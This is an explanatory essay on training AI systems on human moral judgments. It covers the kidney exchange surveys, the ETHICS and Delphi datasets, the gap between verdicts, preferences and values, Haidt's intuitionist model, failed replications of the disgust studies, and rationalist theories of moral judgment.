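# Human moral judgments as training data for learning human values

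## What moral verdicts are used for, and what would make them reliable

Value learning is a branch of AI research that aims to have a system learn its goals from evidence about what people value, instead of having someone write them by hand. A value here is something a person cares about and would still stand by after informed reflection. Hand-written goals tend to go wrong, even when they sound harmless. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) point out that a computer told to minimize harm might conclude that the surest way is to kill everybody. Almost anyone can see what is wrong with that plan, including people who could not state a moral theory.

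Researchers have tried collecting moral verdicts, which are people's stated judgments that a particular act is right, wrong, permissible or better than another. Verdicts are easy to collect, and people will give thousands of them without first settling which moral theory is correct. It is harder to tell whether a machine can learn values from them, because that depends on how people arrive at their verdicts, and psychologists disagree about this. Some think verdicts come mainly from quick intuition, others from reasoning from principles, and others from learned habit or approximate agreement. An engineer who treats verdicts as data takes a position in that dispute, usually without meaning to.

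### One kidney, two patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but medically incompatible donor swap donors. Software looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Often several sets tie, so the exchange needs a way to choose which patients get a kidney this time.

As a proof of concept, Freedman and colleagues let members of the public decide how to allocate kidneys. They first asked 100 people which features of a patient an allocation policy morally ought to take into account, and which it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as a feature that ought to count and 10 times as one that ought not to. The three most popular features (age, drinking habits and general health) went into a second survey, which asked 289 people to imagine having a single kidney to give to one of two patients. One pair consisted of a 30-year-old who had five alcoholic drinks a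 day before diagnosis and a 70-year-old who had one a month, both otherwise healthy.

Each answer becomes one row of data: two profiles and a mark against the winner. With two settings for each of three features there are eight possible profiles and 28 pairs, and every participant judged all 28, which makes 8,092 verdicts. To turn these into numbers an algorithm can use, the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for estimating strength from contests:

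$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the two patients, and $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater picks $i$ over $j$. The positive numbers $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the patients' scores, which a fitting procedure estimates from the verdicts. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, so one patient's score can be set to 1 by convention.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the fitting with a small example. Suppose 100 people judge each pair among patients a, b and c. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times, and b over c 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict counts of 64, 71 and 59. The predictions miss slightly because the model has only two free numbers to fit three observed proportions. It assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices and treats whatever doesn't fit as noise.

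In the real survey, the 30-year-old heavy drinker scored 0.103 and the 70-year-old light drinker 0.070, so the model predicts that about 60% of raters choose the younger patient. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm with one pooled set of scores favours the higher-scoring profile every time, however many people dissented. Such an algorithm would never favour the older patient here, even though the model predicts that about 40% of raters would.

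The best profile (young, light drinker, healthy) scored 1.00 and the runner-up 0.236. Freedman and colleagues say this gap reflects how rarely anybody passes over the top profile, so it doesn't show that the first patient's life matters four times as much. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, their simulated exchange behaved almost identically. The order, which came from a survey that took participants seven minutes on average, mattered a good deal. Over five simulated years, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores, but with them it matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one.

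### Labels, comparisons and behaviour

The kidney survey used comparisons. The simplest alternative is to collect labels. A person reads a description of an act and marks it wrong, acceptable, rude and so on. Training then adjusts a language model to give high probability to those labels by minimizing $-\sum_n \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$, where $s_n$ is the $n$th description and $j_n$ is the human judgment of it. This assumes that raters' labels reflect what they actually think. Unless the labels come in grades, raters also can't record that two acts are both wrong but one is much worse.

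Comparisons handle such cases better, and they need not stop at eight profiles. If each score in the Bradley-Terry formula is written as $p_i = e^{U_i}$, the formula becomes $\sigma(U_i - U_j)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A neural network can now supply $U$ for any text at all. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, trained one on pairs of scenarios with the loss

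$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1) - U(s_2)\big)$$

where $s_1$ is the scenario that people ranked higher. The loss is small when the network scores $s_1$ well above $s_2$ and grows when it gets the order backwards.

Chatbot developers use the same mathematics to build reward models, which are trained on human ratings or comparisons to score outputs. Those scores then guide the training of another model. The raters usually compare two answers to a user's question, so their moral verdicts are mixed with opinions about accuracy, tone and length.

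The remaining route, preference inference, does not involve asking anyone for a judgment. The learner works out what someone wants from their choices or statements, using a model of how wants produce them. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) discusses the best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that would make observed behaviour sensible. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. They remark that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

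Stating a verdict is also behaviour, so preference inference can use verdicts as input. The Moral Machine website collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars and their potential victims. One group of researchers assumed that respondents decide by adding up utilities, and inferred from the answers the utility each respondent attached to, say, a young victim rather than an old one. The results depend heavily on that assumption, because the method assigns utilities even to a respondent who was following a rule such as "never swerve".

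### ETHICS and Delphi

Two projects from 2020 and 2021 tried, on a broad scale, to train AI on moral verdicts. The argument they started continues, although both projects are old by the standards of current AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset from more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. Online workers wrote most of the scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers included a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed. The commonsense part avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. After training, the best model averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder one from which the researchers had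 filtered many of the easy cues. Random guessing would have scored 24.2%, since several of the tasks gave credit only when every example in a related group was right.

One network trained on the well-being part, where workers ranked scenarios by pleasantness, gave some odd scores. It scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, and it scored winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000. People prefer the larger prize, so that error presumably came from the network. But people do respond to wording like that in the cup example, and the scores alone don't show whether that difference came from the workers' rankings or from the network.

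Delphi followed in October 2021, when the Allen Institute for AI put it online for anyone to question. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced it, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest results. Its builders trained an 11-billion-parameter language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments that includes part of ETHICS. That total slightly overstates the human contribution, because some entries are automatic rewrites with the opposite answer attached. For example, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" becomes "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the human labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4 without any such training. It could also adjust its verdicts to context. It judged killing a bear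 wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to the Delphi website easily got racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues later tested for bias with some 8,000 statements that assign a human right to a group, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often when the group was poor or homeless. Adding the word "should" cut the figure to 0.2%, a big effect for one word, although the word also changes the question from how things are to how they ought to be.

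The most serious criticism of Delphi concerned what its training loss rewards, not its embarrassing outputs. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) observed in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that even a perfect result would only reproduce the spread of answers from polling the same population at the same moment. Delphi therefore learned what people say is right, which may or may not be right. Olson (2022) made the same point with a thought experiment in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*. If the labels were flipped, the model would learn the opposite just as readily, so it would acquire true moral beliefs only if its data happened to be right.

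Jiang and colleagues reply that they set out to predict judgments and never claimed to deliver "moral truth". They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in people's judgments of many cases, and who later added that general principles should correct those judgments in turn. They say Delphi supplies the first half of that programme. This is a fair defence of Delphi as a kind of opinion poll, but a weaker defence of using this method to give a machine its goals. Talat and colleagues add that the output "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever the system's builders call it.

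Delphi was later retrained on corrected answers to users' queries, which lowered its error rate on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. A hybrid version, which checked Delphi's outputs against ten written moral rules, did 3.7% better on adversarial cases and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. (AI laboratories now train on written principles as well.) Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* that the gains from training on moral judgments come mainly on situations that resemble ones in the training set, which is a problem if the aim is to learn something more general.

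People still train models on verdicts, often in narrower domains. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave kidney dilemmas to nine language models and found their answers far more uniform than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the eight models with a published figure. Fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions brought the models closer to the human pattern but did not fully reproduce people's hesitation.

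*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the old debate over Delphi by distinguishing two tasks. One is to predict $P(j \mid q, \pi)$, the distribution of judgments $j$ that a population $\pi$ gives to a moral question $q$. The other is to produce a judgment together with a justification that validly follows from some moral theory. A model can succeed at either and fail at the other. *Position* groups ETHICS with the tests that score a match to human judgment, and lists newer tests, including MoralLens and MoReBench, that evaluate the reasoning instead.

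### Verdicts, preferences and values

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using "preference", "verdict" and "value" interchangeably. Suppose a rater wants a kidney to go to her cousin, says it should go to a stranger who has waited longer, and cares about fairness. Her wish is a preference, her statement is a verdict, and her concern for fairness is a value. A preference ranks options and may have nothing to do with morality. A verdict is something a person states, possibly carelessly or insincerely. A value has to survive informed reflection, and nobody can observe it directly in survey answers.

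Writers on alignment have mostly worried about the gap between preferences and values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a person who clicks on a link even though the click neither benefits them nor reflects their values, and notes that preferences may be misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls approaches that treat preferences as the basic material "preferentist". According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers train language models this way today, and the practice rests on assumptions that could well be false, including that preferences adequately represent values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences indiscriminately bundle values with other signals.

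Moral verdicts seem to be better evidence of people's values than preferences are, because people are asked for a moral judgment and not for what they want. But like a preference, a verdict may reflect more than the person's values. It may also reflect their guesses about the facts, their wish to look decent, and, in a choice between patients, which one appeared at the top of the screen.

The word "value" is ambiguous. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. This definition does not require reflection. Kim and colleagues note that "value" can mean either what people find desirable or ethical principles. Observation can establish what people find desirable, but they argue that inferring ethical principles from observation alone derives an "ought" from an "is".

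### Reliable about what?

Suppose a rater gives the kidney to the light drinker over the heavy drinker, when both are 30 and otherwise alike. If she was paying attention, her choice is decent evidence that she currently thinks the light drinker should have it.

Her answer is much weaker evidence of what she would endorse on reflection. If she learned that doctors expect both patients to do equally well, and that the heavy drinker started after the death of a child, she might stand by her answer or be embarrassed by it. A choice made in roughly fifteen seconds (seven minutes for 28 pairs) is little evidence of which. It may be better evidence when the case is simple and all the relevant facts are on the page, which is one reason ETHICS is limited to clear-cut examples.

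A survey respondent's verdict is even weaker as evidence of moral truth than as evidence of what she would endorse on reflection. She could think for a year about whether drinking should affect who gets a kidney, reaffirm her answer, and still be wrong. Whole societies have condoned slavery, and some of their members had thought about it at length. Philosophers disagree about whether there is any moral truth beyond what people would endorse on reflection. Anyone who thinks there is will want more evidence than better surveys can provide, while anyone who thinks there isn't can drop moral truth as a separate target.

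A verdict can also misreport a person's attitude and still be correct. A man might answer "toss a coin, every life counts the same" because a teacher drilled it into him, while privately feeling that the drinker deserves less. He might come to endorse that answer if he thought the matter through. So we need to say what verdicts are supposed to be reliable about before we call them reliable or unreliable.

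Under the definition of a value given above, value learning aims to learn what people would endorse after reflection, but published accuracy figures mostly measure how well models predict people's present attitudes. Delphi's 92.8% accuracy, for example, is for predicting labels from the same pool of raters that supplied its training data, a pool its builders describe as mainly educated, white and American. A model that scores high on this test could score almost anywhere on a test of what those raters would endorse after reflection.

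### Consistency, validity and the trouble with majorities

A moral judgment is consistent if the person gives the same answer when asked again, and valid if the answer reflects the value it is supposed to reveal. Researchers can check consistency by repeating the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave the same people the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions, reasoning that a single answer cannot show a stable preference. Validity is harder to check because there is no separate record of the person's values to compare the answer with.

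A rater who always picks whichever patient appears first will be perfectly consistent as long as the order on the screen stays fixed, but her answers won't show what she cares about. A rater who cares equally about two patients, on the other hand, may pick one on Monday and the other on Friday, and together these inconsistent answers accurately reflect her indifference between them.

The same distinction applies to errors across a crowd. Random error is variation in verdicts that has no consistent direction, so it shrinks when many verdicts are averaged. Systematic error is a shift in one direction caused by something the person does not value, and averaging does not remove it. Suppose 101 people judge a case with two possible answers, one of which fits what they all value.

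- Each person errs independently with probability 0.2. The majority is wrong only if 51 or more slip at once, and the chance of that is less than one in a hundred billion.
- A shared influence, perhaps a loaded word in the question, pushes each person to the wrong answer with probability 0.6. Now about 61 people get it wrong on average, and the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

In the second case, four in ten raters still get it right, but adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 1,001 raters, it is practically certain to be wrong. The extra verdicts give a more precise estimate of what people say under that influence.

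Filtering for agreement doesn't solve the problem either. The 95% rule for the Reddit stories in ETHICS removes cases that split voters, which eliminates much of the random error. But an influence strong enough to sway 97% of voters would pass the filter, and the resulting label would look unusually reliable.

A designer can sometimes make systematic errors cancel out. Freedman and colleagues showed the patients in one order to half their participants and in the reverse order to the other half, so any preference for the patient at the top of the screen roughly cancels in the totals. This works for influences that somebody has thought of and can reverse, but it's not obvious how to reverse the effect of having grown up in a particular country.

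### The sceptical argument

Put together, these points yield an argument against treating verdicts as a straightforward source of values:

1. Verdicts are good data about values only so far as they depend on what the person values.
2. They depend heavily on things the person does not value.
3. The learner cannot tell the two kinds of dependence apart.
4. So training on verdicts teaches the influences along with the values.

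The first premise is close to a definition, though "depend" should be read broadly. If someone's parents instilled a habit because it protected something they all care about, the habit can track that value even when the person isn't thinking of it as they judge.

The second premise depends on the word "heavily". If wording, mood and screen position shift only one verdict in a hundred, an engineer can ignore them. An engineer can also ignore them if they shift many verdicts but in no particular direction, because the errors then cancel out, as they do for the 101 independent raters. The sceptic's argument therefore requires influences that are large and shared by many raters. Whether such influences exist is an empirical question, and different accounts of moral psychology bear on it differently. If verdicts mostly follow from principles and factual beliefs, much of the error consists of mistaken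 beliefs, which information can correct. If verdicts come from flashes of feeling, it may be hard to tell which feelings count as influences and which as values.

The third premise is the most interesting one to challenge. It looks strong when verdicts are the only evidence, and a formal proof about values and errors supports it, but people can sometimes say which influences on their verdicts they reject. Freedman and colleagues note that people's moral judgments show racial and gender biases that those people reject and would not want in a machine. Before anyone compared two patients, their first survey asked what a policy should not consider. Most participants did not find race an acceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out of the patient profiles. This information came from outside the comparisons, and they admit it was incomplete, because a bias can enter through a feature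 that nobody thought to exclude.

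## The intuition-first account: verdicts come before reasons

Freedman and colleagues asked people beforehand what should count. It is harder to find out what did count after someone has given a verdict, because the person may not know. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that people usually don't know. On his account, a quick intuition produces the verdict, and people come up with reasons afterwards, when someone asks for them. They mistakenly believe that their reasoning produced the verdict.

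Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad attached, and without any awareness of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is conscious and takes effort, and the person can observe at least some of its steps. Haidt counts both as forms of cognition, so his contrast is not between emotion and thought. He does not recommend judging by intuition, and he cites work showing that people who follow their moral intuitions on public policy can bring about disastrous results. He called his account the social intuitionist model. Because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment, he offered the model only as a plausible alternative to the reasoning-based theories that dominated the field.

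### A quarrel about Robert

The model has six links. In one of Haidt's examples, a woman tells a friend that a man named Robert has mistreated her. To extend the example to all six links, suppose that the woman is named Ana, that Robert read her private messages aloud at a party, and that she is telling Beth, who likes Robert.

1. Intuitive judgment: Ana sees Robert with her phone and feels at once that he is doing something rotten. Beth, who hears about it later, pictures him clowning and feels that it was harmless.
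2. Post hoc reasoning: Each looks for support for the verdict she already holds. Ana points out to herself that Robert knew the messages were private. Beth remembers hearing that Ana laughed too.
3. Reasoned persuasion: They put these reasons to each other. Haidt thinks that when this works, it works by setting off a new intuition in the listener. If Ana describes the faces of the people listening, Beth may suddenly see mockery where she had seen clowning.
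4. Social persuasion: Ana is Beth's friend and she is upset. That alone pulls Beth towards Ana's verdict, without any argument.
5. Reasoned judgment: Beth reflects that nobody should share private messages without permission, that Robert did, and that he therefore did wrong, whatever she feels about him. If her fondness for him is strong, she may end up with what Haidt calls a dual attitude, saying that Robert was wrong while still feeling that he wasn't.
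6. Private reflection: On the way home Beth imagines standing in that room while someone reads out her own messages. She feels the humiliation, and now she has two intuitions that conflict. She may go with the stronger one or use a rule to choose between them.

Haidt believes that everyday moral judgment consists mainly of the first four links, although he adds that arguments rarely persuade anyone who starts with a strong opposing intuition. He expects reasoned judgment to be rare and to occur mostly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. Philosophers may be the only people who do it often. People sometimes reflect privately, particularly when their intuitions conflict, and they tend to stop as soon as one side feels right. Haidt gives no figures for how often any of this happens.

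### What the learner would be recording

Suppose Haidt is right, and Beth now labels short stories for an AI company. When she marks a story "wrong", the label records her intuition, and a hurried label may record it as accurately as a careful one. Haidt predicts that distracting people while they judge would worsen their reasons but barely change their verdicts. If so, paying raters to think for longer would mostly produce better explanations of the same verdicts.

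Those explanations would be weak evidence of what caused the verdicts. Haidt cites a 1966 experiment in which people took electric shocks, some after swallowing a dummy pill that supposedly caused symptoms such as palpitations. Those who took the pill tolerated four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter of them reported making this connection. The others invented explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a teenager had been good preparation.

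Haidt thinks that people explain their moral verdicts in the same way, by picking a plausible reason from those their culture supplies. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the child who did it will get punished, but they also say that hitting is wrong whether or not anyone punishes it. A machine that treated the stated reason as the children's actual criterion would classify unpunished hitting as acceptable, which contradicts the children's own judgment.

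Asking people for reasons may also change their verdicts. Haidt cites evidence that having to search for reasons for an attitude can temporarily change it. He suspects that the standard interview in moral psychology, in which a stranger challenges every answer, produces unnaturally reasoned judgments that researchers then mistake for ordinary ones.

The social links raise a different problem because a verdict partly reflects whoever the person is talking to. In an experiment Haidt describes, people expecting to discuss an issue shifted their stated attitudes towards their partner's known views before the conversation began. Haidt distinguishes outward conformity from cases where other people's judgments change what someone privately thinks. Anonymity might help with outward conformity, as when Beth labels a story "wrong" because she expects her employer to approve, although she doesn't share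 that view. But if years among her friends have made her feel that the story is wrong, her label already matches her attitude, and anonymity won't change it.

Raters who share an audience or a community will tend to shift in the same direction, so averaging their judgments won't remove the shift. The Reddit stories in the ETHICS dataset seem especially vulnerable to this problem. People who vote after reading other comments have already been subject to social persuasion, so 95% agreement among them is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among people who judged alone.

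### Is an intuition a value?

Haidt's model leaves open whether Beth's flash of feeling expresses something she values or distorts her report of what she values. People would keep some of their intuitions after informed reflection but would clearly give up others.

Haidt and Thalia Wheatley hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read six stories of wrongdoing and condemned the acts more harshly when the story contained their word. It is hard to imagine any of them learning this and still insisting that the word had made the act worse. Beth, by contrast, would probably keep her verdict and think it better supported than before if she learned that her humiliation on Ana's behalf came from imagining herself in Ana's place.

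Many cases are harder to classify. Haidt and two colleagues asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but most still called the acts wrong. Someone's revulsion at the flag story could come from loyalty to a country, which the person may value deeply, or from squeamishness about toilets, and a dataset would record "wrong" in both cases.

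Haidt describes patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the bridge of the nose, who lose much of their emotional response to the world. They still know the moral rules and can reason normally about hypothetical dilemmas, yet they make terrible decisions in their own lives. Haidt takes this as support for the philosopher David Hume, who held that we can use reason to work out that an action will kill innocent people, but reason cannot make us care about them. If Hume was right, a learner that filters out feelings as contamination will discard much of what people value. These patients would presumably also do well at a rating task, so good verdicts don't guarantee that the person giving them cares about much.

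An intuition's origin doesn't settle the matter either. Haidt thinks that evolution partly built in intuitions about sympathy, reciprocity and loyalty, and that each culture then strengthens some and lets others fade. Every value a person holds has a history like this, including the ones they would defend after years of thought.

### Bread, fart spray and clean hands

AI alignment researchers took up this kind of psychology early. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wrote *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the dangers of AI far more capable than people. They imagined an immensely powerful machine that follows its instructions literally. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds, each replaying one pleasant experience forever. They argued that every moral theory they considered goes wrong in a similar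 way, so the machine would need an exact specification of what people want. They then used psychology to argue that people cannot supply one.

Muehlhauser and Helm began with evidence about ordinary desires. They described an experiment in which people defended a choice they had not made, and a patient whose brain hemispheres could no longer communicate. When researchers flashed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere, he got up and walked. His left hemisphere, which handled speech, had not received the command, and he explained that he wanted a drink from the fridge. Muehlhauser and Helm argued that people have no better access to their moral values than to their desires, and that rule-based moral thinking may mostly be rationalization after an emotional reaction.

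They added that people underestimate how much their surroundings affect their moral judgments, citing the smell of fresh bread, a trace of novelty fart spray in the room, and whether people feel clean. Most of these examples, which seem to show that verdicts respond to things nobody values, have since held up poorly.

Psychologists call disgust incidental when its source has nothing to do with the act under judgment. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 experiments, published and unpublished, that induced such disgust with smells, tastes, films, dirty desks and other means. They measured its effect as

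$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{disgust}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

where the two $\bar{x}$ terms are the average harshness of verdicts in each group and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual verdicts vary. The pooled effect was $d = 0.11$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. If verdicts follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen disgusted person would then be harsher than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, where pure chance gives 50%. Disgust explained about 0.3% of the variation in verdicts.

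Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper bound on the effect of disgust. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that experiments were more likely to be published if they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected the published results for this bias, the estimate fell to −0.01. They also pointed out that a participant seated at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that this annoyance could make verdicts harsher even without disgust.

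In the meta-analysis, tastes and smells had a larger effect than other methods, though it was still only small to medium. One experiment with a bitter drink had reported a very large effect. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of eleven teams that repeated that experiment. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, had already repeated two experiments in which feeling clean made verdicts milder. In the first, participants unscrambled sentences containing words about cleanliness. In the second, they watched a disgusting film clip, and some then washed their hands.

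| What participants did | Original effect ($d$) | Effect on repetition ($d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Drank something bitter instead of water | 1.09 (57 people) | probably between −0.30 and 0.30 (1,137 people) |
| Unscrambled sentences about cleanliness | −0.60 (40 people) | −0.01 (208 people) |
| Washed their hands after a disgusting film | −0.85 (43 people) | 0.01 (126 people) |

The headcounts for the bitter drink include a third group, which drank fruit punch. On a scale from 0 to 100, average condemnation in the repetitions was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch. Participants found the bitter drink disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7. One analysis by Ghelfi and colleagues found that it made verdicts about three points harsher than water did. But verdicts were at least as harsh after the punch, which hardly anyone found disgusting, so any effect may have come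 from drinking something with a flavour rather than from disgust.

Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016) also found no direct effect of disgust on verdicts in two samples totalling 1,412 people. The evidence on cleanliness was inconsistent even before anyone tried to repeat the experiments. One study that Muehlhauser and Helm cited had found that feeling clean makes people harsher, the opposite of what the experiments in the table originally reported. None of the repeat studies tested fresh bread, so that example still depends on the original study.

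Disgust may still matter as a lasting trait. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust in general and how severely they judge. That is about 5% of the variation in severity, far more than a smell accounts for, but we can't tell from a correlation which causes which. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more dirt, since much of it, such as dog mess on the pavement, is there because someone broke a rule.

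### What is left of the 2012 argument

Passing disgust now seems unlikely to be one of the large, shared influences that the sceptical argument depends on. Online raters work in different places. If one in ten of them worked near a bad smell, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would move the average verdict by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is too small to be a priority for engineers.

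The failed replications of the smell experiments don't affect two of Muehlhauser and Helm's other claims. Their claim that people often can't identify the causes of their own judgments rests on different experiments, such as the one with the split-brain patient. Their claim that human values are complex rests on brain research, which suggests that at least two systems contribute to choice, one that repeats whatever brought rewards in the past and one that works towards goals. The machine they described, which takes instructions literally, looks dated now that language models can usually tell what an ordinary request means. But a powerful system could still do great damage by pursuing a slightly wrong target, however well it understands English.

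Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion that values are hard to specify therefore still stands, though with less support than it seemed to have in 2012. But that difficulty is the usual reason for collecting verdicts, so it is odd to count it against them. Muehlhauser and Helm considered letting a machine learn from examples and rejected the idea for reasons that have little to do with moral psychology. They feared that the machine would learn coincidental patterns in its examples, and that a superintelligent machine would create situations unlike any in those examples. They preferred to aim at the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have.

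The replications weaken Haidt's model but do not refute it. The hypnosis experiment was among his most direct evidence that a gut feeling can cause a moral verdict, and the meta-analysis found a very small average effect for the group of experiments that includes it. Still, a feeling provoked by the act itself may strongly affect the verdict even if a feeling left over from a bad drink does not. Landy and Goodwin say that their results cannot decide between Haidt's side and the rationalists. The replications are also a reason to be careful with the other studies Haidt cites, including those on social influence, until someone has repeated them with large samples.

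### How much reasoning does the model leave out?

Cordelia Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that private reasoning does more to form moral judgments than Haidt allows. For example, it could shape intuitions over the years. Suppose a student reads about factory farming, argues with herself for months and gives up meat. Ten years later the sight of a steak repels her instantly. An experimenter who timed her response would correctly call it an intuition, but she reasoned her way to it. Her quick verdict would then be rather good evidence of her values, because it comes from conclusions she reached on reflection.

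Haidt allows for this. He approves of experimental schools in which students and teachers made the rules together, with one vote each. He expects years of such practice, along with explicit discussion, to tune students' intuitions about fairness, but he attributes most of the effect to practice and peers. He cites a study of Japanese children whose families moved to California for a few years. Children who spent the years between 9 and 15 there came to feel about friendship as Americans do, while those who arrived later could state the American norms but never came to feel them. This is decent evidence that knowing a norm is different from having the intuition, though we can't infer much from it about someone who reaches a conclusion herself and then lives by it for a decade.

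Private reflection may also be more common than Haidt thinks. Many people remember changing their minds about a moral question while thinking alone. Haidt replies that some of these memories may be illusions and that the genuine cases may come mainly from philosophers. He cites research showing that people asked to defend an opinion look for evidence on their own side and often stop at the first piece they find. That research shows that everyday reasoning is biased, but not that it seldom changes a verdict. Still, Haidt can't dismiss every report of reflection as an illusion, because he names signs of post hoc reasoning. He predicts that people who are rationalizing will try to alter the facts of the story, keep their verdict when the facts change greatly, and take longer to produce their first real reason.

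Haidt rejects the broader charge that he dismisses reasoning altogether. He answers that four of the six links in his model involve reasoning and that three of those can change a verdict. Most of this change happens between people. For example, Ana's arguments may change Beth's opinion even if they don't change Ana's.

Haidt also concedes that reasoning can work objectively when people have time, want to be accurate, have no prior verdict to defend and have no relationship at stake. He says that studies using unemotional, hypothetical dilemmas may meet these conditions. The kidney survey came close to meeting them because its participants were judging imaginary strangers, although they judged quickly. Raters may therefore reason more about such cases than about people in their own lives. Haidt regards such verdicts as unrepresentative of ordinary moral judgment, but that could be an advantage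 for an AI dataset meant to capture what people would endorse on reflection.

Studies differ on whether feelings or beliefs better predict a verdict. In the study that included the flag story, whether people said an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their claims about harm did. Landy and Goodwin describe a later experiment that Goodwin worked on. It set disgust against sympathy by asking whether someone should commit incest to prevent a serious harm. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do the least harm were the best predictor of their verdicts, and the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy predicted less.

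## The rationalist account: verdicts follow from principles and beliefs

Rationalists in moral psychology hold that people reach verdicts by reasoning, applying principles to what they believe about a case. They would therefore expect beliefs about harm to predict verdicts better than disgust does. This psychological claim is about what causes verdicts, but philosophers also use "rationalism" for the claim that reason can discover what is truly right. Either claim could be true without the other. A slave owner could reason carefully from his principles to a monstrous conclusion, and someone else could reach a moral truth through sudden sympathy. Kim and colleagues' warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is" concerns the philosophical claim, but someone trying to work out what produced ten thousand labels needs only the psychological one.

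### Stated principles, hidden principles and learned rules

Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work long dominated the study of moral development, gave people dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. The best known asks whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored the explanation and paid little attention to the answer. One child might say "steal it, or everyone will blame you" and another "steal it, because a life matters more than property". They agree on the verdict, but Kohlberg would place them at different stages of development. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) point out in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* that this method assumes people consciously reason from the principles they state. If so, a dataset that keeps only the verdicts leaves out the explanations, which are the more informative evidence.

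Elliot Turiel, who also thought that people reason from principles they can state, found that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They say hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with her permission. Turiel and his colleagues also argued that many moral disagreements stem from different beliefs about facts. Two people who both object to killing may disagree about abortion because they disagree about when a life begins.

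John Mikhail also holds that moral judgments follow from principles, but he doesn't assume that people can state them. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people judge acts in a similar way. One of the principles he proposes is the doctrine of double effect. Roughly, it sometimes permits a harm that a person foresees as a side effect of doing good, but not the same harm as a means to that good.

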